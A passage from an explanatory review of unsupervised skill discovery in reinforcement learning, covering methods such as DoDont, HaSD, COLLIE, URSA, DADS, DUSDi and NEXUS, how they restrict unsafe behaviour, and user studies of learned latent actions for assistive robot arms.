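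The abstract gives the number of videos as fewer than eight, but the main walking and running tests used four videos of each kind, eight in total. In a smaller test with one video of each kind, a four-legged robot still learned to run in several directions, although the video showed only one. A simulated kitchen test used far more material, an entire existing dataset of demonstrations.

In one experiment, the left half of the environment was hazardous, and the agent scored +1 for each safe area it visited and −1 for each hazardous one. DoDont covered the safe side and largely avoided the hazardous side, while METRA explored both. A handwritten weight of 1 on the right and 0 on the left did better still, as expected for a rule that fits in one line of code. But when the aim was to run without rolling or flipping, a handwritten reward for running, minus a penalty for flipping, failed on the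 cheetah because ordinary movement sometimes triggered the penalty. DoDont's example videos worked better in that case, so examples seem most useful for behaviour that is hard to describe in a formula.

But a classifier trained on videos can learn the wrong difference between them. Kim and colleagues recognised that it might rely on the colour of the floor, which METRA needs to tell directions apart in camera images. In the running tests, they therefore filmed the videos on a plain floor and gave the policy numerical states instead of images. When Yang and colleagues used images of the coloured floor throughout, DoDont's cheetah flipped in more than 35% of episodes. The classifier had learned to rely on the floor and gave high scores to flipped postures that weren't in its videos.

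The method by Yang and colleagues replaces the videos with a written instruction. For numerical states, ChatGPT or Claude writes a short function, such as one that checks whether the cheetah has tilted by more than 90 degrees. A person can read this function before training starts, which isn't possible with DoDont's classifier. For camera images, the CLIP model checks whether the picture is closer to a description of a robot flipping over or of one standing normally. The method then keeps METRA's full reward in wanted states and multiplies it by a number below one in all others.

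A stricter weight didn't always produce safer behaviour. With a weight of 0 for unwanted states, a four-legged robot stayed near its starting point and still flipped in just under 20% of episodes. With a weight of 0.1, it explored more and never flipped. Yang and colleagues also tried combining two rules, training the cheetah both to avoid flipping and to stay out of one area, but it learned only to avoid flipping.

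### When the diversity reward outweighs the penalty

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, add a second reward to LSD's instead of multiplying it. Their method, HaSD, uses

r = α r_H + (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z,

where r_H is a reward learned from human preferences between pairs of segments and α sets how much it counts. A network gives every step a score and adds up the scores in each segment. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first segment is e^R₁/(e^R₁ + e^R₂), so a lead of 1 means a probability of 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the person's choices.

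An earlier method, *Controlled Diversity with Preference* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2023), used preferences to restrict skills to desirable regions. A skill could still reach a desirable region by a bad route, so HaSD scores the whole path.

Whether the agent avoids a hazard depends on the size of α. Suppose a robot has 20 steps of one metre each and its code rewards every metre eastwards with 1. The direct route crosses three metres of hazard. Going around takes four sideways steps, which leaves 16 for going east. If r_H is −1 for each step in the hazard and 0 elsewhere, the totals are:

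| α | Straight through | Around |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 16 |
| 1 | 17 | 16 |
| 2 | 14 | 16 |

With α = 1, the agent is penalised for every hazardous step and still does better by crossing. It goes around only when α is above 4/3, and that threshold changes with the width of the hazard and the length of the detour. Multiplying the reward by 0 inside the hazard and 1 outside doesn't solve the problem, even with a perfect classifier, because the direct route earns 17 and the detour 16. A weight that is never negative can cancel the reward for a hazardous step, but it can't make that step worse than standing still.

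Hussonnois and colleagues warn against a negative α, which would lead the agent to discover skills contrary to human values. In the example, α = −2 would raise the direct route's total to 26, and the agent could get an even higher total by staying in the hazard. The better the network has learned where the hazards are, the more reliably a negative α would lead the agent to them.

A variant of HaSD trains one policy for a range of α values, so a user can choose α after training without giving more feedback. In a circular room with four hazards, raising α made the skills safer but less varied, and setting it to 0 produced skills much like LSD's, which ignored the hazards. Anyone with access to this setting can therefore make the agent less safe.

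### Spreading a few ratings over many states

Luan and colleagues return to multiplication in COLLIE, but without training a classifier. Each state in a rated segment takes the segment's rating of bad, neutral or good. To find the weight for a new state, COLLIE measures its distance in METRA's feature space to the nearest bad, neutral and good states. If these distances are d₀, d₁ and d₂, the weight is

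w(s) = (e^(−d₁) + 2e^(−d₂)) / (e^(−d₀) + e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂)).

For example, a state at a distance of 0.5 from a bad state, 2 from a neutral one and 3 from a good one gets a weight of 0.30. If the distances to the bad and good states are swapped, the weight is 1.70. The weight never quite reaches 0, so unwanted movement always gets a small reward.

The method relies on the idea that nearby states should get the same rating. This often fails for raw states, because a standing robot and a fallen one at the same spot may differ only in a few angles. METRA keeps states close together when they are a few steps apart, and Luan and colleagues assume that consecutive states should usually get the same rating. When they used ordinary distance between raw states instead, the safe-coverage score in a no-flipping test fell from 216 to 104. The assumption is weakest at the edge of a pit, where a single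 step separates a good state from a bad one.

Most tests used 40 rated segments of 20 steps each. The table gives the percentage of visited squares that were safe. DoDont was adapted to learn from data collected during practice, without expert videos.

| Task for the ant | METRA | Adapted DoDont | COLLIE | Handwritten weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the northern wedge | 20.4 | 93.4 | 96.9 | 92.6 |
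| Stay inside a circle | 23.9 | 36.7 | 80.9 | 94.3 |
| Avoid four holes | 74.7 | 83.2 | 90.6 | 98.9 |

COLLIE comes close to the results of the handwritten weight with little feedback, but nearly one in ten of the squares it visited was still in a hole. The percentages also count each square once, however long the ant stayed there. An agent can score well by hardly moving. DIAYN scored 100% in the test with holes but covered only about four squares.

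Even correct information about the hazards may not be enough to keep skills away from them. When a simulated car had to avoid scattered hazards, only 37% of the squares it visited were safe with the handwritten weight, compared with 28% for METRA. One possible reason is that crossing a hazard can still increase the total reward even when the steps inside it earn none, as in the 20-step example.

The rule can also keep the agent from learning some safe behaviour. In the test with holes, neither COLLIE's ant nor the ant with the handwritten weight explored the safe ground behind the holes. Luan and colleagues attribute this to METRA, where the best path for a code goes past the hole and continues in the code's direction instead of turning in behind it.

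In the test with holes, multiplying METRA's reward by w(s) gave a safe-coverage score of 1,149, while adding w(s) gave only 354. Kim and colleagues also found multiplication better for DoDont. An agent can earn an added bonus by staying in one good place, but it has to move to earn a multiplied reward.

### A limit on expected cost

On a physical robot, a fall can do damage during training as well as afterwards. Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, trained a four-legged Unitree A1 directly in the real world with a method called URSA. The user writes a cost c(s) that is zero or negative only in safe states. URSA then estimates the total cost to expect from state s under code z,

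C(s,z) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …],

where c₀ is the cost now, c₁ the cost one step later, and so on. The policy has to earn as much task reward as possible while doing what the code asks for and keeping C(s,z) at or below zero for every skill. With γ = 0.995 and 20 steps a second, a cost 30 seconds ahead counts only 5% as much as one now.

Training enforces the limit through a multiplier λ between 0 and 1, which another network sets for each state and code. When λ is 0, the policy is trained to earn reward and follow the code, regardless of cost. When λ is near 1, it is trained almost entirely to reduce the cost. The constraint therefore works like a weight that rises when the limit is broken, and unlike HaSD's α, its value doesn't have to be guessed beforehand. But URSA learns its estimates of both C and λ from movements predicted by a model of the robot, and it would let a dangerous skill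 through if it underestimated the cost.

What the limit means also depends on the formula for the cost. For learning varied ways of walking forwards, Grillotti and colleagues used

c(s) = 0.7 − uprightness.

If uprightness runs from 0 for a fallen robot to 1 for a perfectly upright one, the cost is −0.3 when the robot stands and 0.7 when it lies down. A robot that stands 70% of the time and lies on the ground for the other 30% has an average cost of 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, so it still meets the limit, ignoring the discount for later steps. In a second experiment, on following target speeds, the cost could not go below zero, so good posture at one moment could not make up for a fall at another.

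URSA also restricts its repertoire of 4,096 codes, adding a new one only if the robot was in a safe state when it recorded the corresponding features. This check has two gaps. During practice, URSA draws codes from the neighbourhood of the stored ones, so it can pick a code it never recorded. Also, being safe at one moment doesn't establish that the robot can keep up the same behaviour safely. Grillotti and colleagues report a related problem with speed. The robot followed fast targets less accurately, probably because it could reach some speeds for an instant but not sustain them.

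After five hours of data collection on the real robot, URSA's skills helped it adapt to damage. URSA did better than the other methods in three of five real damage scenarios and five of nine simulated ones. In simulation, its skills covered four times as many combinations of average joint angles as the comparison methods' skills. These results measure how useful and varied the skills are. Grillotti and colleagues don't report how often the robot fell, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well the constraint worked. People still had to bring the robot back when it left the training area.

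### Safe from one start, harmful from another

A code can pass every check and still cause harm later. Suppose a code moves a robot five metres east in five steps, and a hazard lies between 5.5 and 8.5 metres east of the starting point. The robot stops before the hazard, so the code remains available. If someone selects it again, the robot passes through the hazard at six, seven and eight metres. With a penalty of 1 for each hazardous step, the total rises from 0 on the first run to 3 on the second.

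Removing the code would prevent this, but it would also remove a skill that is safe from the original start. A cost estimate such as C(s,z) depends on the state, so it can distinguish the two cases if training has covered the second position. An option's initiation set could do the same by blocking the skill at five metres. URSA's repertoire stores codes without start states, so it can't distinguish the two cases by itself.

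HaSD provides some evidence on new starting points. The agent learned its skills starting from the centre of the circular room. A meta-controller then used them to travel between random places, choosing a new code at every step. It was rewarded only for reaching the goal and received no information about the hazards.

| Skills from | Goals reached | Average hazard cost |
|---|---|---|
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
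| LSD | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| SMERL with preferences | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 |

The preferences still had an effect in the new task, as HaSD's cost was 44% lower than LSD's for almost the same success. But the skills didn't stop the meta-controller from entering hazards. The version of SMERL in the table, which prioritises the learned preferences over diversity, had the lowest cost but missed nearly a third of its goals. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of new starting points from that of switching codes at every step.

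Like a new starting point, damage to the robot can make a safe code unsafe, for example when a four-legged robot loses the use of a leg. Grillotti and colleagues note that some of URSA's skills share gaits that depend on the same limb, so one broken joint can affect many codes.

### Who decides what is unsafe

These methods need somebody to define unwanted behaviour, and in most of the experiments that was the researchers or a program they wrote:

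| Method | Form of the rule | Who supplied it in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| DoDont | Videos | Mainly trained policies for the wanted behaviour |
| HaSD | Choices between two segments | A program; the researchers in one trial |
| COLLIE | Ratings of segments | A program; human labellers on one task |
| URSA | A formula for the cost | The researchers |

DoDont uses only a few videos, but they can take a lot of work to make. For the walking and running tests, Kim and colleagues made the videos of wanted behaviour by training expert policies for more than two million steps on the actual task rewards, so someone had already expressed that behaviour as a reward. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) raises a similar concern about the effort of preparing varied example motions, and proposes guiding discovery with the rules of simple games, which take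 only a few lines of code.

HaSD needs a lot of feedback. With only 40 answers, its skills were about as safe as LSD's. In the trial with human choices, the researchers gave 1,400 answers in an hour and trained the preference network on them beforehand, with similar though noisier results. COLLIE's human labellers gave 40 ratings per run on the task of keeping the ant inside a circle, and the safe-coverage score was 361, compared with 362 for the program. The labellers rated drawings of paths with the rule in front of them, so the test shows that people can apply a clear boundary, but not whether they would agree on where to draw one.

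Hussonnois and colleagues object that a rule written in advance can't cover dangers nobody foresaw, whereas a person watching the training can respond to new ones. But that person can only respond to what the agent has already done. HaSD doesn't use the preferences at the start of training, and COLLIE phases in its ratings over the first fifth, so both let the agent explore hazards early on. This is acceptable in a simulator but risky on a real robot. URSA's formula applies from the start, but only to dangers its designers foresaw.

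These rules work without naming the skills. They apply to states, such as positions south of a line or a body tilted too far, so they also cover skill codes that nobody has run. Restricting states is much easier than naming skills, but it works best when the danger is visible in a single moment. A humanoid carrying a glass of water on its back, an example from the HaSD paper, may reach the right place without any clearly unsafe posture. People can reject the whole segment, but HaSD's network still represents their objection as a sum of scores for individual steps.

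Meaningful codes do help when a person wants to edit the set of skills. When URSA's codes give the share of time each foot spends on the ground, a designer could remove every gait in which any foot is on the ground less than half the time, without watching the robot perform them. This filtering is only as reliable as the match between the code and the behaviour, and in URSA's speed tests that match got worse as the targets became more extreme.

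## Putting skills in sequence: DADS and NEXUS

Most tasks require several skills in sequence. The simplest approach is to have a meta-controller learn the order by trial and error.

### DIAYN's meta-controller

Eysenbach and colleagues tried this with DIAYN's skills. Their meta-controller received the same observations as the skills, and each skill it chose ran for a fixed 100 steps on the ant and 10 on the half-cheetah.

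The ant had to visit five waypoints in a set order and earned a reward only when it reached one. The cheetah had to bound over hurdles. On both tasks, the meta-controller did better than three methods that don't use skills: TRPO and soft actor-critic, which are general learning algorithms, and VIME, which adds a bonus for exploring. In a simpler test with a moving point, the researchers spread 25 goals evenly over the space to avoid picking favourable ones. The reward rose with the number of skills.

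Because the skills had already been trained, the task reward couldn't shrink them to single steps, as happened to the option-critic's options. The meta-controller makes only ten choices over a thousand steps of the ant's movement, but it still chooses among unnamed codes. It learns which codes lead to reward and doesn't predict where a skill will take the ant.

### Optimal behaviour that no skill covers

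A meta-controller can only use the skills it has. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proves that skills learned by maximising mutual information don't, in general, include the best policy for every task.

They describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. In a world with three states, this gives three numbers that add up to one, which can be plotted as a point on a triangle. The points that policies can reach form a shape with flat sides and corners. For any reward that depends only on the state, at least one best policy lies at a corner, and every corner is best for some reward.

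The learned skills also lie at corners, so each is the best policy for some task. The proof bounds their number using the fact that, at the optimum, all the skills in use are equally far from their average, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). With |S| states, the average has |S| − 1 free numbers, and the shared distance is one more unknown. Each distinct skill adds an equation, so there can be at most |S| skills, unless the corners line up in a special way. But there can be as many as |A|^|S| corners, where |A| is the number of actions. With ten states and four actions, that is at most ten skills for up to 1,048,576 corners. In one of the paper's three-state examples, training finds only two skills.

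A short list makes skills easy to name but leaves gaps when people want to combine them. Adding codes, even continuous ones, doesn't fill these gaps because the extra codes select copies of existing skills.

The theorem considers each skill separately, but switching between skills can produce some of the policies that no single skill provides. Suppose two skills choose different actions in each of ten states. A controller that can switch at every step can combine them into 2¹⁰, or 1,024, policies. A controller that has to keep each skill for 100 steps has far fewer options. Either way, the controller can never take an action that neither skill takes in that state. The theorem also assumes that mutual information is maximized exactly and on its own, without DIAYN's bonus for random actions.

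The paper's other main result is more favourable. The skills' average state distribution is the best starting point for an agent that has to adapt to an unknown reward, if that reward turns out to be the worst possible one for the agent. This assumes an idealised form of adaptation that adjusts the state distribution directly, whereas real training adjusts a network's weights. The result is a reason to treat the skills as a starting point for further training, although their names could then no longer describe what the skills do, as with Wayfarer's options.

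### DADS: learning what each skill will do

Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, make skills easier to combine by training them to be predictable. DIAYN's discriminator guesses the code from a state. Their method, DADS, instead trains a network q(s′|s,z) to predict the next state s′ from the current state s and the code z. The objective is

I(s′;z|s) = H(s′|s) − H(s′|s,z).

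The first term is large when the skills, taken together, lead to many different next states. The second is small when the next state is easy to predict once the code is known. Training alternates between two steps. The network q learns to predict the movements the agent has just made, and then the policy learns to earn the reward

log [ q(s′|s,z) / average of q(s′|s,zᵢ) ],

where the average runs over codes zᵢ drawn at random. If q gives the observed next state a probability of 0.8 under the code in use and 0.2 on average under random codes, the reward is log 4, or 1.39. If every code leads to the same prediction, the reward is 0, however accurate that prediction is.

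This changes which behaviours are worth learning. DIAYN's half-cheetah learned flips, but DADS discourages them because the landing is hard to predict. Sharma and colleagues report that the ant rarely flipped over and that the humanoid found stable ways of walking. Predictable behaviour can still be unsafe, as when a robot always walks into the same pit.

For the ant, the code was a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, and q received only the ant's position on the floor. The direction of travel changed smoothly with the code, much as it does in LSD. The skills were also more consistent than DIAYN's, even though DIAYN's discriminator also received only the position. When the researchers ran the same code repeatedly, the DADS paths stayed close together, while the DIAYN paths spread out.

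### Planning over codes without names

Once q can predict what each code does, a planner can put codes in order without any further learning:

1. It proposes many sequences of codes, with each code held for several steps.
2. It uses q to simulate where each sequence would take the agent, and scores the simulated path with the reward for the task, such as closeness to a goal.
3. It moves its proposals towards the sequences with high scores and repeats the first two steps a few times.
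4. The agent runs the first code of the resulting plan, and the planner starts again from wherever the agent has ended up.

In the third step, the planner forms the new proposal by averaging the sequences, weighting a sequence with score r in proportion to e^(γr), where γ sets how strongly scores affect the weights. Suppose γ is 1 and the planner compares two sequences that begin with the codes 0.2 and 0.8 and score −3 and −1. Their weights are 12% and 88%, so the first code in the next round of proposals centres on 0.73.

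This works even if nobody names the codes. A person could also use q to draw the robot's expected path on a map before it moves. This prediction from the current state gives them much of what a good name would. But q predicts only what it was trained to predict. If that is the robot's position, the map won't show whether the robot arrives upright or knocks over a vase on the way. The network may also be wrong in places the robot has never visited.

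### Navigation results

Sharma and colleagues tested the planner by sending the ant to goals up to 15 metres away in each direction and measuring its average distance from the goal over the run. They compared DADS with a leading method of the time that predicts the effects of single actions. DADS did better, even against a version of that method trained on the test goal. Continuous codes also worked better than discrete ones.

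The researchers then replaced the planner with a learned meta-controller. It could steer the ant to different goals with DADS skills but not with DIAYN skills. They attributed the failure with DIAYN to how much its paths vary. With DADS skills, the meta-controller did about as well as the planner but needed another 200,000 steps of experience for each goal.

The failure with DIAYN skills contrasts with the success DIAYN's own paper reports on the five-waypoint task. The tasks were different, and other researchers had already found that DIAYN's skills travelled less when trained with a different learning algorithm. The comparison therefore supports the idea that predictability helps in combining skills, but it doesn't show that DIAYN's skills can never be combined.

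A third test compared the planner with an agent trained to reach any goal within a 20-by-20-metre square. Both did well inside the square. The goal-trained agent's performance dropped suddenly outside it, while the planner's declined gradually as the goals moved out to 30 metres. When the reward came only at the goal, the goal-trained agent couldn't navigate at all, but the planner could still reach goals up to about 20 metres away.

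### DADS on a real robot

In *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020) adapted DADS to reuse old experience, which made it up to four times as efficient. They trained it on D'Kitty, a small four-legged robot, for 20 hours over three days, in a walled area four metres square that they later enlarged. The robot learned to stay upright within the first hour. After five or six hours it had a regular gait but moved in fairly random directions, and after about 16 hours it could move reliably in several directions.

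The team then ran 20 trials with randomly chosen codes. The robot travelled an average of 2.17 metres in ten seconds and fell in one trial (5%). It also walked towards a goal box by planning over its skills, but the paper gives only example paths and videos of this, not a success rate.

People had to stand the robot up after falls, tighten its screws and sometimes replace its motors. The robot was also attached to cables, and the team found that the cables' pull encouraged different gaits for different directions. A code that makes the robot walk towards the far wall with the cables attached might therefore do something else without them, and q would have to learn the difference.

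### DUSDi: one part of the code for each part of the state

Skills are also hard to combine when each one changes several things at once. *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Stone and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent driving a car. If every skill sets the speed, steering and headlights together, the agent can't switch on the lights without also changing how it drives.

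Their method, DUSDi, splits the state into factors s¹, …, sᴺ, such as speed, steering and headlights, and gives the code one part for each factor. The objective is the sum over all factors of

I(Sⁱ;Zⁱ) − λ I(S^¬ⁱ;Zⁱ),

where S^¬ⁱ stands for every factor except i. The first term rewards part i of the code for affecting its own factor, and the second penalises it for affecting the others. Two discriminators estimate these terms, one guessing part i from its own factor and the other from all the rest.

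This makes skills much easier to name. With three factors and five settings for each, there are 5³, or 125, complete codes, but a person only has to learn what 15 settings do. The designer's choice of factors also determines half of each name in advance. For example, part 3 is designed to control the headlights, though which setting means "on" is still arbitrary. The parts act at the same time, so the agent can combine skills in parallel as well as in sequence.

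The objective encourages this separation but doesn't guarantee it. Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.1 in all their experiments. With two headlight settings, making them easy to tell apart adds up to log 2, or 0.69, to the reward per step, while keeping the setting from affecting the other factors adds at most 0.07. The researchers keep λ below 1 because some factors can't change alone. For example, an agent that moves one object with another has to move both. They also estimate the unwanted influence with a lower bound, because an upper bound is hard to compute, so a weak discriminator may miss some of that influence.

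Hu and colleagues added DUSDi to DIAYN and tested it on a moving point, a two-legged walker, a group of agents and a simulated robot. They report that meta-controllers learned complex tasks much better with these skills than with skills from earlier methods. The method needs a state that is already divided into factors, which simulators usually provide. When the input is camera images, another network must first find the factors, and the names are only as clear as those factors.

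### When one option can follow another

Knowing what each skill does isn't enough to plan a sequence, because each skill must also be able to start where the previous one ends. In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) work out what an agent needs to know to judge a plan made of options. A plan of two options is certain to run only if the second option's initiation set contains every state where the first can end, given where it started. In a longer plan, the same test applies to each pair of consecutive options.

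Suppose a robot has to unlock a door. Its first option, "drive to the lock", stops anywhere within 30 centimetres of the lock. Its second option, "turn the key", can start only if the robot is within 20 centimetres of the lock and its gripper holds the key.

| Where the first option ends | Has the robot driven to the lock? | Can "turn the key" start? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm away, holding the key | Yes | Yes |
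| 25 cm away, holding the key | Yes | No |
| 10 cm away, key dropped on the way | Yes | No |

The first option does what its name describes in all three cases, but the plan fails in two of them. If the robot never drops the key and its stopping distances are spread evenly from 0 to 30 centimetres, the plan works two times out of three. A designer could make the first option stop closer, or insert a third option that starts anywhere within 30 centimetres and ends within 20. For uncertain cases like this, Konidaris and colleagues replace the sets with probability distributions, so the agent can estimate a plan's chance of success.

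The dropped key shows why side effects matter. An option that changes only the robot's position can't undo what an earlier option achieved, such as picking up the key. Konidaris and colleagues show that options which set some variables and leave the rest unchanged lead to an especially compact description that standard planning software can read. DUSDi's penalty pushes skills toward this kind of selective change.

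Most discovered skills are allowed to start anywhere, so they pass the test automatically. The second skill will always run, but it may not do anything useful. Sequencing these skills usefully depends on knowing the states from which each one has the effect people want, and nobody has specified those states. DADS helps because its predictable skills end in a smaller range of states, and its planner uses q to check what the next code would do from those states.

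The start and end states of options can also be used to define symbols for planning. Konidaris and colleagues define a symbol as a name for a set of states, with a test for whether the current state is in the set. A robot that can approach a key and a lock, pick up the key and open the lock can plan with four yes-or-no facts: whether it is near the key, is next to the lock, holds the key, and has opened the lock. The same four facts work on a small grid, on a large grid and for a physical robot. In one experiment, a robot learned its own symbols from its sensors. One symbol marked the states in which a cupboard door was open, which the robot needed to know before it could pick up a bottle inside. But the method starts from a given set of options and learns when they work, and people still have to inspect the learned symbols to name them.

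Recordings can also suggest which orders work. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) divides unlabelled recordings of Minecraft and a similar game into numbered skills, then looks for pairs of numbers that recur. If "3, 1" appears repeatedly, it becomes a new unit that can form part of larger ones. The units can match recognisable routines, such as collecting wood and then building a workbench. But a recurring order may only be a habit, and the recordings don't show whether the second skill could have started without the first.

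### NEXUS: goals first, then readable rules

*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) introduces NEXUS, which avoids the naming problem by specifying each skill's goal before training. A neural network learns each skill, and a short program chooses among them.

For Seaquest, the submarine game, there are three skills. "Surface" earns reward when the oxygen supply refills, "rescue divers" when the submarine picks up a diver, and "fight enemies" when the score rises, with a penalty for losing a life. All three learn from the same stream of play, so a skill can improve while another one is in control. The program checks its rules in order at every step:

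1. If oxygen is low or the submarine has collected all the divers, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue divers.
4. Otherwise, fight.

A reader can tell from this that a submarine low on oxygen will head for the surface even when a shark is beside it. They can reverse that priority by swapping the first two rules. The program chooses a skill again at every step, so it doesn't rely on the previous skill having finished.

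OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted the skills, rewards and rules from the game's manual, but the researchers changed much of the draft. They cut GPT-4o's four Seaquest skills to three, rewrote rewards, set the thresholds for "low" and "close", and reordered the rules, in which GPT-4o had put avoiding threats first. For Crafter, a survival game, they wrote the skill rewards themselves.

The names are therefore only as accurate as the rewards behind them. For example, "Fight enemies" is rewarded for any rise in the score, even when the submarine has not destroyed an enemy.

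### Three checks instead of 23.56

Emunds and colleagues compared their rules with those of NUDGE, an earlier method whose rules choose individual actions such as moving left or firing:

| | NUDGE | NEXUS |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules choose | Actions | Skills |
| Rules | 16 | 4 |
| Conditions in total | 46 | 4 |
| Average checks per decision | 23.56 | 3 |

The last row shows how many conditions the program tests before it reaches a decision. In NEXUS, the four rules take 1, 3, 4 and 4 checks, an average of 3. The average gives every rule the same weight, although some apply far more often than others during play.

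The comparison also favours NEXUS because its rule count leaves out the neural networks. NUDGE's 16 rules explain why the submarine turned left, while the four NEXUS rules explain only why it was trying to rescue a diver. The shorter program is probably more useful to a supervisor who wants to follow the agent's aims, but it may not contain what someone investigating a collision needs to know.

### Intended goals

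Agents trained on Seaquest's score tend to shoot enemies and neglect the divers, although the aim of the game, according to its manual, is to rescue them. Emunds and colleagues therefore counted divers. In Kangaroo, where a mother climbs platforms to reach her child, they measured how far up the level the agent got. PPO and PQN are standard learning methods that don't use skills, and BlendRL combines action-level rules with a neural policy.

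| Agent | Divers collected | Divers, enemies removed | Kangaroo level completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.7 | 4.7 | 33% |
| PQN | 4.8 | 4.0 | 47% |
| NEXUS, learned meta-controller | 9.2 | 6.7 | 71% |
| NEXUS, fixed rules | 12.4 | 41.0 | 84% |
| NEXUS, rules and learned choice | 10.8 | 15.3 | 86% |
| NUDGE | 4.1 | 7.3 | 110% |
| BlendRL | 15.8 | 55.6 | 102% |

With fixed rules, NEXUS collected more than twice as many divers as PQN and scored 2,229 points to PQN's 1,361. Part of this advantage comes from the manual, because NEXUS has a reward for collecting divers and PQN doesn't. But even when PQN received the skill rewards in addition to its own, it learned some of the behaviours but failed to coordinate them, so the division into skills seems to matter too.

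Removing the enemies should make Seaquest easier, and the fixed rules handled the change well because the "enemy is close" rule never applied. The version with a learned meta-controller gained nothing from the change and collected fewer divers. The fixed rules were less robust in Kangaroo, where removing the threats cut their progress from 84% to 52%.

BlendRL did better than NEXUS on all three measures, although its diver counts varied much more between runs. Emunds and colleagues attribute BlendRL and NUDGE's strong results in the simplified games to extensive hand-written logic, which takes more work to produce and is harder to read. The evidence therefore favours NEXUS over agents without rules, but not over every agent that uses rules.

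### What the rules leave open

In the version that combines rules with a learned choice, the rules can allow several skills at once, and a network picks among them. The rules always allow fighting. When they also allowed surfacing, because oxygen was low or all the divers were aboard, the network chose to surface 70% of the time. A person who had read the rules would know what the agent might do the other 30% of the time, but not why. Making these choices at random hurt performance, so the agent's performance depends on a part that people can't read.

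Emunds and colleagues claim to explain why the agent selects a skill and what that skill is trained to achieve, but not how the agent moves while using it. The rules depend on knowing where the objects are, and the experiments took this information directly from the games. When the researchers made the system miss 10% of detections and added small errors to the rest, all the agents did much worse at Seaquest unless they had trained with the same noise.

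Emunds and colleagues leave a user study to future work. Their counts of rules and checks measure the program's length, so a study still needs to test whether people who have read the program can predict the submarine's behaviour better than people who have only watched it play.

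## People steering robot arms through learned latent actions

Research on assistive robot arms does include tests with people. A person with a joystick replaces the meta-controller and picks a new code at every moment. Most of these codes have no names, so the studies provide evidence on whether people can learn to use a code they can't describe.

### Two numbers for seven joints

An assistive arm may have seven joints, but a joystick has only two axes. Designers usually handle this by adding modes, so that the joystick, for example, moves the gripper across the table in one mode and raises and turns it in another. The effect of each joystick direction is then easy to name, but switching modes is tiring. *Learning State Conditioned Linear Mappings for Low-Dimensional Control of Robotic Manipulators* (Przystupa, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2024) cites earlier findings that opening a door or picking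 up an object can take 30 to 60 mode switches.

Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions*, replaced the modes with a mapping learned from demonstrations. Someone guides the arm by hand through tasks such as pouring, while the system records the state s and the joint velocities a. Two networks then train together:

1. The encoder turns s and a into a latent action z, usually a pair of numbers.
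2. The decoder φ(z,s) reconstructs a from z and s.

Training reduces the squared error ‖a − φ(z,s)‖². The version people used also keeps the distribution of z close to a bell curve, which discourages abrupt changes in motion. After training, the researchers discard the encoder and use the joystick's position as z. Latent action models trained on video have a similar structure but don't receive the commands a.

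The decoder needs the state because two numbers can't describe every movement of seven joints. Pushing the joystick up might bring an empty gripper closer to a cup, but tilt the cup once the gripper holds it. In one simulation where a five-joint arm followed a wavy line, decoders without the state reconstructed the arm's movements about as badly as principal component analysis, which uses the same directions everywhere. Decoders with the state had only 1% to 4% as much error.

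This also makes the codes harder to name, since "up" doesn't mean the same thing throughout a task. In a longer paper, *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots*, Losey, Jeon and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that latent actions don't always correspond to words such as "stabbing" or "cutting".

### What a usable code requires

Instead of names, the researchers ask for three properties:

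- *Controllability*: for any two states in the demonstrations, some sequence of latent actions takes the arm from one to the other.
- *Consistency*: the same latent action has similar effects in nearby states. If T(s,a) is the next state and d is a distance suited to the task, then d(T(s₁,φ(z,s₁)), T(s₂,φ(z,s₂))) must stay below some small ε whenever s₁ and s₂ are closer than some δ.
- *Scalability*: larger latent actions cause larger changes in the state.

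Controllability means that a route exists, but a person may not find it. Consistency applies only to nearby states, so the effect of the same push could gradually change as the arm moves. If the resulting motion turned by 5 degrees for every centimetre the gripper moved, the push would move the gripper in the opposite direction after 36 centimetres. Training encourages these properties but doesn't guarantee them.

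### Marshmallows, apple pie and tofu

The 2021 paper brings together the main tests of the method:

| Participants | Task | Comparison | Result with latent actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Place a fork above a chosen marshmallow | Records of 24 other people who used modes, with different levels of automatic help | Right marshmallow in 44 of 50 trials; less time and a shorter path than with the best level of help |
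| 11 | Make a mock apple pie | Direct control of the gripper, with two joysticks and a mode button | Less time and less joystick movement |
| 10 | Cut tofu and assemble a dessert | Direct control; both controllers with and without automatic help | Fastest when combined with automatic help |
| 2 disabled men | Cut tofu and assemble a dessert | Direct control, set up like the one on their own arms | Dessert in under 2 minutes instead of over 5 |

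In the apple-pie study, participants poured in ingredients, put away the containers and stirred the mixture. The time saved was consistent from person to person, with an average about twice the standard deviation. Participants rated latent actions as easier, less effortful and more natural, but didn't clearly prefer them. Some explained that direct control gave them more freedom.

However, this study isn't a pure test of unnamed codes. Losey and colleagues rotated the codes by hand to line up with the joystick, so that, for example, up and down controlled pouring. Participants also had a sheet that labelled the joystick inputs.

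In the tofu study, the robot estimated the probability b(g) that the person wanted each goal g, such as a particular plate. It then combined the person's command with its own movement towards the likely goals:

a = (1 − α) φ(z,c) + α Σ b(g)(g − s),

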